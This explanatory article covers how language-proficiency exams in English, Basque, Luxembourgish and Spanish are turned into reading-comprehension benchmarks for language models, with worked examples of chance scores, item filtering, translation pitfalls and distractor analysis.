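# Reading-comprehension benchmarks made from language-proficiency exams

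## What is a reading-comprehension benchmark made from a language exam?

A reading-comprehension benchmark is a fixed set of texts and questions that researchers use to measure how well a computer program answers questions about what it reads. Today the program is usually a large language model, which has learned to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. An exam-based benchmark uses texts and questions that teachers or exam boards first wrote to test people learning a second or foreign language.

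Most such papers are multiple-choice. An invented example shows the form:

> The library closes at six on weekdays, but on Thursdays it stays open until eight so that people can come after work.
>
> Why does the library stay open later on Thursdays?
>
> (A) So that working people can use it.
>
> (B) Because staff finish work at eight.
>
> (C) Because it closes at six on weekdays.
>
> (D) Because a reading group meets there.

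The sentence about opening hours is the passage, the text a question is about. The question and its answer options make up an item. Option A is the key, the option counted as correct. The other three are distractors, wrong options that should tempt a reader who has not followed the passage. B and C reuse words from the passage, and D is plausible but the passage doesn't support it. Real passages are longer and usually have several items. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) collected English exams for Chinese pupils, and its passages average about 320 words with three or four items each. *Latxa* (Etxaniz, Sainz and colleagues, 2024) includes EusReading, a set drawn from Basque exams, in which the text for a single item averages more than 5,000 characters.

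A developer gives the model the passage, the question and the options, and records which option it picks. Accuracy is the share of items on which the pick matches the key. It has to be compared with the chance score, which is the accuracy expected from random guessing. The chance score is 1/k for an item with k options, so 25% with four, and the average of 1/k over all items where the number of options varies. Some EusReading items have fewer than four options, so its chance score is 25.83%. If a reader knows the answers to a fraction p of four-option items and guesses blindly at the rest, the expected accuracy is p + (1 − p)/4, so a score of 40% corresponds to p = 0.2. Real guessing is seldom blind, though. A reader who can rule out only option D in the library item has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

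Reading is only one part of a language exam, and often a small one. Etxaniz and colleagues took 5,169 short items on grammar, vocabulary, spelling and other skills from the same Basque exam papers for a separate set, compared with 352 for EusReading. In *Testing Low-Resource Language Support in LLMs Using Language Proficiency Exams*, Lothritz and Cabot (2025) gave 45 models the Luxembourgish exams of the Institut National des Langues Luxembourg (INLL), where reading accounts for 155 of 630 questions. A test that only copies an exam's format does not meet the definition. TELEIA, a Spanish benchmark, is one example. According to *Leaderboard Spanish Language Benchmark for Artificial Intelligence Models (TELEIA)* (2026), its vocabulary and grammar part follows the format of a test from the Instituto Cervantes, Spain's public body for promoting Spanish abroad.

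### The CEFR levels

Many language exams carry a level from the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR), which the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states, drew up in 2001. According to lifelong-learning.lu's *CEFR*, the framework was revised in 2018 and exists in 40 language versions. It has six levels, each defined by what a learner can do: A1 and A2 for basic users, B1 and B2 for independent users, and C1 and C2 for proficient users. A reader at A1 understands familiar everyday phrases, a reader at B1 gets the main points of a clear text on a familiar subject, and a reader at C2 easily understands practically anything. The library passage, with its everyday words and one clause of purpose, would suit a learner at about A2. The levels rank difficulty for people, and a higher level is not always harder for models. Lothritz and Cabot found that most of their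 models did better on the B2 paper than on the B1 paper (88.4% against 81.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model overall). The difference came largely from the reading questions, and they could not explain it.

### Why developers reuse exams

The Council of Europe's *Reading comprehension*, a guide for people who write language tests, treats comprehension as an internal process that an examiner can only infer from what the reader does, and acknowledges that specialists don't agree on what it consists of. Writing questions that draw out the right evidence takes skill, and exam writers have already done this work. Lai and colleagues used exams partly for this reason. The questions in the large reading datasets of the time were generated automatically or written by crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, and both methods introduced a lot of noise.

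Instead of using exams, researchers can have new texts and questions written. For *MCTest*, Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013) paid crowdworkers to write children's stories with questions, then had to correct at least one thing in 66% of the first 160 stories. They had considered buying standardised tests but decided against it because a crowd can produce more material, its many authors bring more variety, and nobody else owns the copyright. Ownership is still a problem with exams. The INLL exams are proprietary and closed to the public, as *LuxIT* (2025) notes, and the licence on Cambridge's exam data forbids researchers to pass copies on.

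The simplest advantage of these benchmarks is that they are easy to mark. A program compares the model's choice with the answer key, so two laboratories marking the same answers will agree. Lothritz and Cabot also had models write headlines and short descriptions, which have no answer key. They needed another language model to judge these, and they repeated the procedure three times because its verdicts varied.

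Exams also make it possible, at least in principle, to compare programs with people. *Overview of QA4MRE 2013 Entrance Exams Task* (Peñas, Miyao and colleagues, 2013) describes a task in which programs answer English reading questions from Japanese university entrance exams. The appeal was that applicants have to pass the same test. *PROFE 2026* is a competition on Spanish proficiency exams at IberLEF, an evaluation campaign for Spanish and other languages of the Iberian peninsula. It scores systems by accuracy because human candidates are scored that way too, and a system passes an exam if it gets more than 60% of the answers right.

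Benchmarks made from language exams seldom include the exam candidates' results. The human scores that Lai and colleagues report for RACE, 85% on the middle-school exams and about 70% on the high-school ones, come from crowdworkers who answered 500 sampled questions, not from the pupils who took the exams. The clearest exception is Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *The Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (2023), which contains test-takers' responses to 120 English reading tasks. For 78 of these tasks it also gives, for each answer option, facility (the share of candidates who answer correctly) and discrimination (how well an item separates strong candidates from weak ones). With this data, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2023) could study in *CamChoice* how candidates' answers were distributed across all the options, including the wrong ones.

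Researchers often use exams for smaller languages mainly because little else is available. Lothritz and Cabot chose them because Luxembourgish, with nearly 600,000 speakers, has few evaluation tools. Basque already had reading tests, but Etxaniz and colleagues wanted to avoid translating existing sets. Translated questions carry traces of the source language in their wording and cover topics that mattered to their original audience. The case for exams is even stronger for grammar and spelling, since a question about Basque case endings has no English original to translate.

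### Certificates, school exams and exams for native speakers

A certification exam shows outsiders, such as employers and universities, what level a learner has reached. EGA, the source of EusReading, is the official certificate of Basque at C1. The Instituto Cervantes awards the DELE diplomas for Spanish, which have six exams for adults, one for each CEFR level, according to FEDELE's *What is the DELE exam?* Cambridge's reading tasks range from B1 to C2, and almost half target B2. Boards like these have the resources to check their questions carefully. Liusie and colleagues describe a pre-test stage in which new questions are often tried out before they appear in a real exam.

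Teachers in China wrote RACE's questions for pupils aged 12 to 18 who take English as a school subject. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the vocabulary and sentence structure are simpler than in news or Wikipedia articles. School exams and exams set by national institutions overlap. The Japanese entrance exams test a school subject, but a national centre sets them for the whole country, and the Instituto Cervantes has versions of the DELE for schoolchildren between 11 and 18.

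It is unclear whether PROFE's exam papers are old DELE exams. IberLEF describes them only as exams that Instituto Cervantes developed over many years to evaluate students. *IC-UNED-RC-ES* (2025), the public record of the data from Instituto Cervantes and UNED, likewise describes exercises for assessing the institute's own students. UNED, Spain's distance-learning university, digitised the papers. It is safer not to treat a PROFE score as a DELE result.

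An exam for native speakers assumes they know the language and tests something else. Etxaniz and colleagues also built a set of this kind, EusExams, with 16,774 questions from tests that prepare people for public-service posts in the Basque Country. Many of the questions are about local services and law, and a fluent speaker who has not studied for the post would get plenty of them wrong. A learner's exam tests the language itself, so anyone who understands the sentence about the library can answer the question.

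| Set | Language | Who the exam was for | Size | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | English | Chinese pupils aged 12–18 | 97,687 items | Lai and colleagues |
| Entrance Exams 2013 | English | applicants to Japanese universities | 46 items | Peñas and colleagues |
| EusReading | Basque | candidates for the C1 certificate | 352 items | Etxaniz and colleagues |
| INLL exams | Luxembourgish | learners, A1–C2 | 155 reading items | Lothritz and Cabot |
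| PROFE, all exams | Spanish | learners, A1–C2 | 3,544 multiple-choice answers, plus matching and gap-filling | IberLEF |
| Cambridge reading set | English | learners, B1–C2 | 120 tasks of several items each | Cambridge University Press & Assessment |

### From MCTest to small test sets

Researchers tested programs on reading long before they used language exams to do it. Richardson and colleagues trace the work on story understanding back to 1972, and mention a 1999 system that relied mostly on matching words and found the sentence that best answered a question 40% of the time. Their own benchmark, MCTest (2013), resembled a school reading test but was not one. It had 500 short stories written in words that a seven-year-old knows, each with four multiple-choice questions.

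Real exams came into use the same year with the Entrance Exams task at CLEF, a European forum that organises shared evaluations. Of the 27 groups that showed interest in the task, which used Japanese exams, only five submitted answers, and some of the others said that the questions were beyond the state of the art. The organisers scored the entries with c@1, a variant of accuracy that gives no credit for a wrong answer but some credit for a blank, equal to the share of all questions the system got right. If a system gets R of n questions right and leaves U blank, c@1 = (R + U × R/n)/n. The best entry left 23 of the 46 questions blank and got 13 right, which gives (13 + 23 × 13/46)/46 = 0.42. Another entry answered every question, got 16 right and scored 0.35. Chance was 0.25, or 11 to 12 right answers, so both entries' leads over chance depend on only a few questions.

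The task ran twice more. *Overview of CLEF QA Entrance Exams Task 2015* (Rodrigo, Peñas and colleagues, 2015) reports that the top score on the English papers was 0.45 in 2014 and 0.58 in 2015, when the test had grown to 89 questions. The organisers counted a reading test as passed at a score of 0.5 and asked systems to pass more than half of the 19 tests. Only the two entries from Synapse Développement, a French company, did so. The next team's best score was 0.36, and the organisers could not tell what limited the other systems.

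One possible explanation was a shortage of examples. Neural networks at the time had to learn each task from thousands of solved examples, and neither MCTest nor the entrance exams had that many. RACE was the first large set made from exams, and Lai and colleagues used about 90% of its items for training. Even so, their best network scored only 44.1%, compared with 32.2% for a word-matching program and 24.9% for guessing. *Machine Reading Comprehension*, a 2019 survey by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, already listed RACE with two other sets made from exams, CLOTH and ARC.

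The newer sets no longer include training data. A language model can now take an exam from instructions alone, or after seeing a few solved examples, so a few hundred test items are enough, which is about as many as are available for a small language. EusReading appeared in 2024 and the Luxembourgish study in 2025. *LuxIT* then reused the INLL exams only to check whether small models had improved after extra training in Luxembourgish. IberLEF presents the lack of training data as an advantage, arguing that the older sets are mostly in English and that their training items are so similar to their test items that a good result reveals little about reasoning. PROFE's organisers provide no training material and keep the answers private. Two of them, Anselmo Peñas and Álvaro Rodrigo, had worked on the Entrance Exams a decade earlier, when the top score was 0.58. In the 2025 round of PROFE, the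 best system answered 95.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and the fifth-best 91.1%, according to ODESIA (2025), a Spanish site that tracks such results.

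## How is a past exam paper turned into a test set?

Before the PROFE competition could start, UNED had to obtain the exam papers, turn them into files and store the answer keys, so the competing systems did not see the papers in the form a learner does. Anyone who builds an exam-based benchmark does similar work, and most of the decisions involved cannot be seen in the final score. RACE shows these decisions best, because its makers list their filters and other researchers have since checked what the filters missed.

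### Getting the papers

Lai and colleagues collected English exams written by teachers from three large free websites in China. They checked that the material contained no sample questions from copyrighted exams such as the SAT, TOEFL and GRE, but that check does little to settle the copyright status of the teachers' own exams. For EusReading, Etxaniz and colleagues collected the reading sections of EGA exams from 1998 to 2008 and released them under an open licence. An exam generally has ten reading questions, so the 352 items must come from about 35 exams.

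The other three sets depended on the exam's owner. INLL gave its exams directly to Lothritz and Cabot, who run a public leaderboard of the results. The exams are not public, so outsiders can look up a model's score but not the questions.

Cambridge University Press & Assessment publishes its own set, available to anyone who registers and accepts a licence for non-commercial use. The licence bans passing copies on. Researchers may quote fewer than 100 words of the data, and they need approval before releasing a model or statistics derived from it. They may only give the data to models that run locally or to commercial services that keep none of it for training. The word limit means an article can hardly print a whole passage with its questions, so readers largely have to trust its account of the examples.

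The Spanish set required a formal agreement between UNED and Instituto Cervantes to create a digitised collection of reading tasks for evaluating comprehension in AI systems. BOE's *Resolución de 2 de junio de 2021, de la Subsecretaría* (2021), a notice in Spain's official gazette, published the agreement, and BOE's *Resolución de 26 de mayo de 2023, de la Subsecretaría* (2023) announced an addendum that modified and extended it. The first PROFE competition followed in 2025.

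### Reading the answer keys

One of the three Chinese websites stored its answer keys as images. Lai and colleagues ran two optical character recognition (OCR) programs, which turn pictures of text into text, and discarded every answer on which the two disagreed. This method suits the task because the programs only had to tell four printed letters apart. Suppose each program misreads a letter with probability e, independently of the other, and is equally likely to choose any of the three wrong letters. Both produce the same wrong letter with probability e²/3, which is one in 30,000 for an error rate of 1%.

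Real errors are less independent than that, since a smudged image can cause both programs to misread a letter. Even so, misread letters are probably a minor source of wrong keys in RACE. Comparing the two programs' readings can't catch a key that the teacher or the website got wrong.

### What the filters removed and what they missed

Lai and colleagues started with 137,918 passages and 519,878 questions, and ended with 27,933 passages and 97,687 questions, less than a fifth of the original questions. They dropped every question that did not have exactly four options, every passage or question with an image or a table, and every duplicate passage. They also dropped all questions containing the word "underlined" or "paragraph", because plain text does not reliably preserve underlining or paragraph breaks, and a question about the meaning of an underlined word cannot be answered without the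 underlining. They do not report how many questions each filter removed.

The keyword filter also removes questions that only mention a paragraph in passing, and questions that test a skill exam writers care about, working out an unfamiliar word from its context. Zyrianova, Kalpakchi and Boye (2023), in *EMBRACE*, audited RACE's high-school test set and counted at most 74 of its 3,498 questions that concern vocabulary or the structure of the text.

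The filters did not remove everything they should have. Liang, Li and Yin (2019), in *A New Multi-choice Reading Comprehension Dataset for Curriculum Learning*, added questions from Chinese college exams to RACE to make a larger and harder set. According to Zyrianova and colleagues, they noticed that RACE still contained some duplicates and questions with "underline" or "underlined" in them. The duplicates matter more, because if a copy of a test passage is in the training set, a model trained on that set has already seen the passage.

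Zyrianova, who had taught English as a foreign language, did most of the manual audit, and all three researchers met regularly to discuss doubtful cases. They excluded the vocabulary and structure questions and four passages that were lists, tables or forms, then graded the remaining 3,424 items by the worst fault in the passage, the question or the options. Only 200 items had no fault. Another 2,160 had faults only in the passage, and in 1,203 of these the faults were severe, a class that includes missing text, grammatical errors and OCR errors. The most common fault in the options was overlap (two options that are not clearly distinct), which affected 283 items.

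The figure of 200 is less alarming than it sounds, because a missing space next to a comma is enough to fail an item, and one fault in a passage counts against every question on it. If only severe problems count, 1,326 items remain, just under 39%. Lai and colleagues had checked only whether an item was unambiguous and had a correct answer, and judged 94.5% of their sample valid. Readers can often answer a question correctly despite a misspelt word in the passage, and typing faults probably have little effect on a language model, which has trained on plenty of untidy web text. Overlapping options are more serious because they cast doubt on the answer key. Zyrianova and colleagues report that another team, concerned about wrong keys in the high-school part, verified its questions and that only 800 passed.

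### Exercises that are not multiple choice

Exams for learners contain several kinds of exercise, and RACE's makers discarded whatever did not fit their format. The INLL papers mix multiple-choice questions with blanks that the candidate has to fill in. Lothritz and Cabot wanted a single prompt for the whole exam and an easier analysis of errors, so one of them, who speaks Luxembourgish at a native level, rewrote the open questions as multiple choice. The rewritten questions are easier because a model only has to recognise the right word in a list, and can guess, whereas a learner who fills a blank has to produce the word. The researcher, not the exam board, also wrote the distractors for these questions.

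UNED kept the exams' original formats. IC-UNED-RC-ES contains 282 exams, with 855 exercises and 6,146 scored answers, according to IberLEF. Of the answers, 3,544 are multiple choice, 2,309 belong to matching exercises and 293 to gap-filling. In a matching exercise, the candidate pairs texts from two lists, such as descriptions of people looking for a flat and advertisements for flats, and one list can contain extra texts that match nothing. In gap-filling, the candidate puts removed fragments back into a text. Keeping only questions with four options, as in RACE, would have excluded at least the matching and gap-filling answers, 42% of the total.

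Leaving out gap-filling would also have removed exercises mainly from the exams for stronger learners. In *VICOMTECH at PROFE 2025*, Platas, Bellido and colleagues describe a Basque research centre's entry, which won all three of that year's subtasks. They observe that gap-filling typically appears only in exams at B1 or above, because it makes the candidate go back and forth between the options.

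In these formats, a guesser who assigns each text to a different one of m candidates at random has an expected accuracy of 1/m, which is about 14% with seven candidates, compared with 25% for a four-option question. The answers also depend on each other, so swapping two texts loses two points, and if every candidate has a partner, it is impossible to get exactly one pairing wrong. A score of 80% on matching is therefore not the same improvement over guessing as 80% on multiple choice, and an average over all 6,146 answers doesn't show this difference.

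### Mixed numbers of options

Even sets that look uniform may not be. Etxaniz and colleagues describe EusReading's questions as generally having four options, but their table of statistics gives two to four. The chance score of 25.83% makes it possible to estimate how many items fall short of four. Let n₂ be the number of items with two options and n₃ the number with three. Compared with a four-option item, a three-option item adds 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 to a guesser's expected number of right answers, and a two-option item adds 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. For the whole set this gives

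chance = 1/4 + (n₃/12 + n₂/4)/352.

Setting this to 0.2583 gives n₃ + 3n₂ = 35. If the range in the table is right, at least one item has two options, so between 13 and 33 of the 352 items have fewer than four. Random guessing would get about three more answers right over the whole test than if every item had four options, which is too few to matter.

The effect is larger in a set of 221 Spanish questions that Platas and colleagues collected from exam-preparation websites to try out their systems. The questions have two to four options each, with an average of 3.56. The chance score is between 28.7% and 30.5%, depending on how many questions have only two options. This is higher than 1/3.56, or 28.1%, because when the number of options k varies, the average of 1/k is higher than 1 divided by the average of k.

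The Luxembourgish exams may be the most affected. Lothritz and Cabot sorted their 310 reading and listening questions into finer categories. The largest, with 152 questions, is labeled RC_TF, presumably for true or false. If those questions have two options and the others four, blind guessing yields (152/2 + 158/4)/310 = 37.3%. A reader who assumed 25% would think a model scoring 37% had learned some Luxembourgish.

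### Translating an item

Most languages have little exam material, so a builder may want to translate some from English. Platas and colleagues did this to get training data for PROFE. They took the 2,500 RACE high-school questions with the longest passages and tried translating them into Spanish with Itzuli, a specialised translation system, and Gemma 3, a language model from Google. Itzuli was more accurate on full sentences, so they used it for the passages. It often failed on the questions, because many are unfinished sentences that the options complete.

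Their example is a question about 3-D printing. The English stem ends with "will probably", and each option continues it with a bare verb ("change", "be applied", "forbid", "take the place of"). Spanish marks the future in the verb ending instead of with a separate word like "will", so the future tense has to move into the options. Itzuli correctly dropped "will" from the stem, but then translated three of the options with infinitives, *cambiar*, *prohibir* and *tomar*. The result reads roughly like "the technology probably to change". Gemma 3, which could take the question and its options together, wrote *cambiará*, *prohibirá* and *reemplazará*, which fit the stem.

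Platas and colleagues worry that a model may pass over the correct option because it does not fit the question grammatically. Itzuli's translation could also lead a model to pick an option on grammar alone, without reading the text about 3-D printing. Itzuli rendered option B with *se aplique*, a subjunctive, which Spanish allows after *probablemente*, so B is the only option that finishes the sentence properly. This clue was not in the Chinese teacher's original, and it may well point to a wrong answer.

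Using full sentences as options would avoid this particular problem, but a more general one would remain. Exam writers adjust the options to each other word by word in one language, and a translator who handles them one at a time undoes that work. Platas and colleagues translated RACE only for training. In a test set, the same mistake would directly affect the scores.

### Dividing and describing the set

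Lai and colleagues set aside 5% of each school level in RACE for development, which researchers use to tune their systems, and 5% for the final test. They split the data by passage, so all questions on one text stay together. The test set has 1,436 middle-school questions and 3,498 high-school questions. High-school questions make up 71% of a single overall RACE score, so a model that does well on the easier middle-school questions gets limited credit for it.

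PROFE's organisers divided their exams by year. IberLEF planned to use about half of them in 2025 and keep the rest hidden for the next edition. The organisers don't release the answer keys, so anyone who wants to score a system has to do it through the organisers. Instituto Cervantes and UNED set 1 October 2026 as the publication date for the exercises, still without answers.

Documentation is the step that builders most easily neglect, which causes problems for later users. Zyrianova and colleagues found that RACE's passages come without dates or authors, and often without titles, so they had to leave questions about such details out of their analysis. To find EusReading's option counts, users have to do a calculation like the one above or open the files. The Spanish set is the most fully documented. IberLEF refers readers to *A Spanish Language Proficiency Dataset for AI Evaluation*, which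 Anselmo Peñas, Álvaro Rodrigo and five others published in the journal *Information* in 2026. Two of the seven are from Instituto Cervantes, so people who know how the exams were made helped describe them.

The table sets the five collections side by side. A dash means that the description of the set gives no average length.

| Set | Level | Items | Passage length | Options | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
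| RACE | school pupils aged 12–18, no CEFR level | 97,687 | 322 words on average (231 middle school, 353 high school) | 4 | free download |
| EusReading | C1 | 352 | 5,340 characters on average | 2–4 | open licence |
| IC-UNED-RC-ES | A1–C2 | 6,146 scored answers, 3,544 of them multiple choice | – | vary by exercise, 16,570 in all | exercises without keys, scoring through the organisers |
| INLL exams | A1–C2 | 630, of which 155 reading | – | multiple choice, some rewritten from open questions | closed exams, public leaderboard |
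| Cambridge reading set | B1–C2 | 120 tasks of several items each | – | 4 | registration and non-commercial licence |

The passage lengths are given in different units. At five or six characters per word, including spaces, an average RACE passage has fewer than 2,000 characters, so a model has to read about three times as much text for one EusReading question. Etxaniz and colleagues recommend their set for testing models on long texts for this reason.

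### What stays behind in the exam room

Lai and colleagues dropped every question that needed an image, and the first PROFE was text only. For 2026, IberLEF added a limited number of exercises with images. In some of them, the images are the answer options. In others, the images contain either information that the question needs or nothing useful, and the system has to work out which. A1 learners often read things like bus timetables and labelled photographs, so a set without images is likely to leave out more of the beginners' papers than of the advanced ones.

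The listening part of an exam becomes a reading test. For the Luxembourgish exams, Lothritz and Cabot used transcripts of the listening part and renamed the category "conversation comprehension" to make this clear. A transcript has no accent, background noise or speed, and a model can reread it. Across all 45 models, they found no statistically significant difference between scores on these questions and scores on the reading questions, as one would expect if both are reading tests. However, the large models did better on the reading questions, perhaps because written conversation is an unusual kind of text.

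All five sets leave out writing and speaking because those parts have no answer key. The Basque grammar and vocabulary items that Etxaniz and colleagues took from the same exams come from the *atarikoa*, the first qualifying test for the EGA certificate, and their data includes nothing from the later stages.

Models are also given the questions differently from exam candidates, who can see the whole page and use the wording of one question to understand another. Platas and colleagues sent their models one question at a time, and Lothritz and Cabot put theirs in random order. Both choices make the test a little harder for the model, or at least remove an aid that candidates have.

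Time limits probably have the opposite effect, and a larger one. IberLEF describes PROFE as testing systems under the same conditions as people, which is true of the marking, but people also have to finish the exam within a set time. Zyrianova and colleagues cite the OECD, which runs the international PISA school tests, as observing that people reading in a foreign language can be slow and still understand difficult texts if they have enough time. Learners therefore lose some exam marks because they read slowly, which doesn't affect a model's score. None of the five sets includes the time candidates had for each passage, so nobody can correct for this when comparing a model's accuracy with a pass mark.

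## What makes a good set of answer options?

The wrong answers limit how hard a multiple-choice question can be. If the distractors in the library item gave absurd reasons for the late opening, such as a volcano, anyone could find the key without the passage. An item writer needs wrong answers that tempt some readers but that nobody can defend after a close reading. Exam boards try new items out on people before using them because it is hard to tell whether an item meets both conditions just by reading it.

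### Writing and trialling

*Materials for the Guidance of Test Item Writers*, from the Association of Language Testers in Europe (ALTE), divides the work of producing test items into commissioning, vetting and editing, pretesting, item analysis, and calibration, which puts the difficulty of all items on one scale. A Council of Europe guide to test development has much the same stages.

Editors can catch some faults by reading the items. The key must be the only answer that a careful reader could defend. The options should be about equally long and all fit the question grammatically, or candidates may choose the one that stands out, whatever the passage says. The key also shouldn't copy the passage's wording. In the library item, option C repeats "closes at six on weekdays" and the key repeats almost nothing, so a reader who relies on the extractive shortcut, picking the option that shares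 the most words with the passage, gets the item wrong.

Other faults only show up in candidates' answers. Cambridge tries new questions on native speakers and on students chosen for their level, according to *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (Liusie, Raina et al., 2023). If the statistics or the experts point to a problem, Cambridge keeps the question out of live exams and pretests it again. The same analysis can follow a live exam, and it includes a check on whether a question is unfairly hard for one group of candidates (Cambridge English, *Research Notes 59*).

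Many exams are never trialled. Richter and Medel Romero (2020) analysed a multiple-choice English placement exam that 50 new students took at a Mexican public university, and found it critically deficient on every measure they used. Trialling doesn't always fix weak items. Coniam reports that after people who were not testing experts had spent a long cycle writing and trialling tests, only half of the tests were reliable and few of the items were good. RACE doesn't include pupils' answers, so nobody can check how its distractors worked on the pupils they were written for.

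### Facility and discrimination

Item analysis starts from two numbers. Suppose N candidates answer an item, and let v be 1 for a candidate who gets it right and 0 for one who doesn't. Facility is the share who get it right:

F = (sum of v over all candidates)/N.

Discrimination is the correlation between v and the candidates' total scores on the test. For an item marked right or wrong, it works out as

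r = (M₁ − M₀)/σ × √(F(1 − F)),

where M₁ is the average total score of those who got the item right, M₀ the average of those who got it wrong, and σ the standard deviation of all the total scores. It is positive when stronger candidates are more likely to answer correctly. A low value, as Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, explain, suggests that the item doesn't measure what the rest of the test measures and may have to go.

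In a made-up example, ten candidates take a ten-question test that includes the library item. Their total scores are 9, 9, 7, 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 3 and 3, with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. Six of them choose the key, so facility is 0.6. Those six score 9, 9, 7, 6, 5 and 3, an average of 6.5, and the other four average 5.25. The correlation between choosing the key and total score is therefore r = (1.25/2) × √0.24 = 0.31. This is close to the average of 0.335 that *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports for the 793 items in the Cambridge set.

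Each total score includes the point for the library item itself, which inflates the correlation. Leaving that point out lowers r from 0.31 to 0.06. The effect is large because the test has only ten questions, and it would be slight on a long test. Chen and colleagues leave the item out in their own calculations, but could not establish exactly how Cambridge computed its published values.

The same two numbers can describe each option, with "chose this option" in place of "got it right". Suppose the other four candidates split between B and C:

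| Option | Share who chose it | Their average total score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (key) | 60% | 6.5 | 0.31 |
| B: staff finish work at eight | 20% | 6.5 | 0.13 |
| C: it closes at six on weekdays | 20% | 4.0 | −0.50 |
| D: a reading group meets there | 0% | – | undefined |

C is a good distractor because it attracts weak candidates. B is suspicious because the people who chose it did as well on the whole test as those who chose the key, which the overall discrimination of 0.31 does not show. With two people this means nothing, but with two hundred an examiner would reread option B and might notice that it is partly defensible, because the staff of a library that shuts at eight probably finish at about eight.

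### A distractor that nobody chooses

None of these candidates chose option D, so the library item effectively gave them three options. Cambridge University Press & Assessment published its values for each option so that researchers can find which part of an item causes it to underperform. Liusie and colleagues count 448 items with these values, each answered by at least 100 candidates. They call a distractor poor if fewer than 10% of candidates choose it.

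Easy items are less likely to meet this threshold. Three distractors can only reach 10% each if at least 30% of candidates get the item wrong, so any item with a facility above 0.7 must have at least one distractor below the threshold, however well it is written. A threshold of 5%, which is also common, moves the limit to 0.85. Examiners need some easy items to separate the weakest candidates from the rest, so a distractor that nobody chooses is a reason to review the item, but not always to rewrite it.

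In the Cambridge data, average facility is between 59% and 69% at every level from B1 to C2, because candidates take the exam for their own level. The 40% or so who answer wrongly are split among three distractors, so each draws about 13%, not far above the threshold. Liusie and colleagues also report how often the key was the most popular option, and their percentages work out to 406 of the 448 items. On the other 42, a single distractor drew more candidates than the key. Such an item can still be good if the candidates who choose that distractor are the weak ones, which only the discrimination of the options can show.

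Chen and colleagues report that discrimination falls as the level rises, from an average of 0.41 at B1 to 0.24 at C2. At C2, 23 of the 62 items score 0.2 or less, compared with 10 of the 140 at B1. They don't explain the drop, but it could be that people who attempt a C2 exam are more alike in ability and so harder to separate. The data come from pretesting, so the set may include items that Cambridge later changed or rejected.

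### The STARC scheme

In most exams, the writer's reason for including a particular distractor is lost once the paper is printed. Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020), in *STARC*, set out a scheme that records it. STARC stands for Structured Annotations for Reading Comprehension, and every item has the same four types of option:

- A is correct. It depends on the critical span, the stretch of text that holds the information needed to answer, and normally doesn't repeat its wording.
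- B is a plausible misunderstanding of the critical span.
- C draws on a different stretch of text, the distractor span. It may borrow words from there, or state something true that doesn't answer the question.
- D sounds plausible but has no support in the text.

The library item fits the scheme. Its critical span is the clause about staying open until eight so that people can come after work. A candidate who chooses B has found the right clause but connected "eight" and "work" wrongly, and probably needs help with grammar. A candidate who chooses C has read the passage, or at least recognised some of its words, but has answered with a fact about other days. Choosing D, the reading group, gives no evidence that the candidate understood any of the passage. The options from A to D are therefore ordered by how badly comprehension failed. A single wrong answer is weak evidence, though, because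 a candidate who guesses blindly will choose each distractor a quarter of the time.

Berzak and colleagues add rules against elimination, which means finding the key by comparing the options with each other. Ideally, all four options are worded similarly, or all four are worded differently. If three are alike and one stands out, the odd one should be an A, B, C or D equally often across the whole set. In the library item, the key begins with "So that" and the other three options begin with "Because", so a candidate who has learned to pick the odd one out gets the mark. Changing the key to "Because people with jobs need later hours" would fix this.

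The scheme also discourages writers from making B the opposite of A. When two options contradict each other, a shrewd candidate will assume that one of them is right and ignore the rest. Length is another well-known cue, because the correct option often needs extra words to be exactly true, and a candidate who notices this can choose the longest option. STARC asks writers to keep option lengths comparable across the set and, where possible, within each question.

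OneStopQA, the dataset that Berzak and colleagues built with the scheme, contains 486 questions on 30 *Guardian* articles that a publisher had adapted for learners of English. Each article has three levels of difficulty, and the questions work with all three. The researchers wrote the questions themselves, so it is not an exam-based benchmark. Options A, B, C and D average 7.2, 7.6, 8.1 and 6.9 words, so choosing the longest option would not be a good strategy overall. Lengths can differ more within a single question. In one about the purpose of a 1961 drugs convention, the correct answer has five words and option B has thirteen.

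The STARC team piloted each question on 32 people recruited online, who guessed an answer, read the paragraph and answered again. The team revised a question as too easy to guess if more than 60% chose the key before reading. They also flagged a question if, after reading, fewer than 50% or more than 95% chose the key, or more than 30% chose one distractor. They had no rule for distractors that hardly anyone chose. In a later experiment, 10.3% of readers' answers were B, 6.8% were C and 2.2% were D. By the Cambridge definition D would usually be a poor distractor, although these readers were paid volunteers, not learners taking an exam at their own level. STARC keeps D to catch people who have not understood or not read the text.

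### How many options are worth having?

An exam board might as well drop an option that very few candidates choose. *Distractor functioning in modified items* (Rodriguez, 2014) calls the number of options by far the most studied issue in item writing, and summarises Rodriguez's 2005 meta-analysis of 27 published articles. On average, cutting the options from five or four to three had little or no effect on the items' difficulty, how well they discriminated or the reliability of test scores. This is probably because few candidates had chosen the options that were removed. If 2% of candidates choose D, removing it can raise the share of correct answers by at most two percentage points. *How Many Options is Enough for a Multiple-Choice Test Item?* found, across three testing programmes, that items seldom contain more than three useful options. Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should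 a Multiple-choice Question Have?* (2018) quotes Rodriguez's advice to write one correct option and two plausible distractors, since in most cases only three options are feasible.

The main benefit of three-option items for an exam board is that candidates can answer more of them in an hour, so the test can cover more of the language, as Rodriguez argued in the original meta-analysis. This benefit disappears when a model takes the test, because models aren't timed and the number of items is limited by how many the exam contained. Removing the fourth option still raises the chance score from 25% to 33%. An option that human readers ignore can also lead a guessing model to a wrong answer, so the advice to use three options is sound for exams but a poor reason to remove options from an existing benchmark.

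An item can also have fewer usable options than the four it lists. If two distractors mean the same thing, neither can be the single right answer, and a candidate can discard both. *Assessing Distractors in Multiple-Choice Tests (2023)* describes a program that checks for this by estimating how close in meaning each pair of distractors is as answers to the question. The item's diversity score is 1 minus the average over all pairs. The paper applies the score to the Cambridge items and to RACE++, the version of RACE with college exams added. This score could help find overlapping options like those in Zyrianova and colleagues' audit of RACE.

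### Structured options in Luxembourgish and machine-written options

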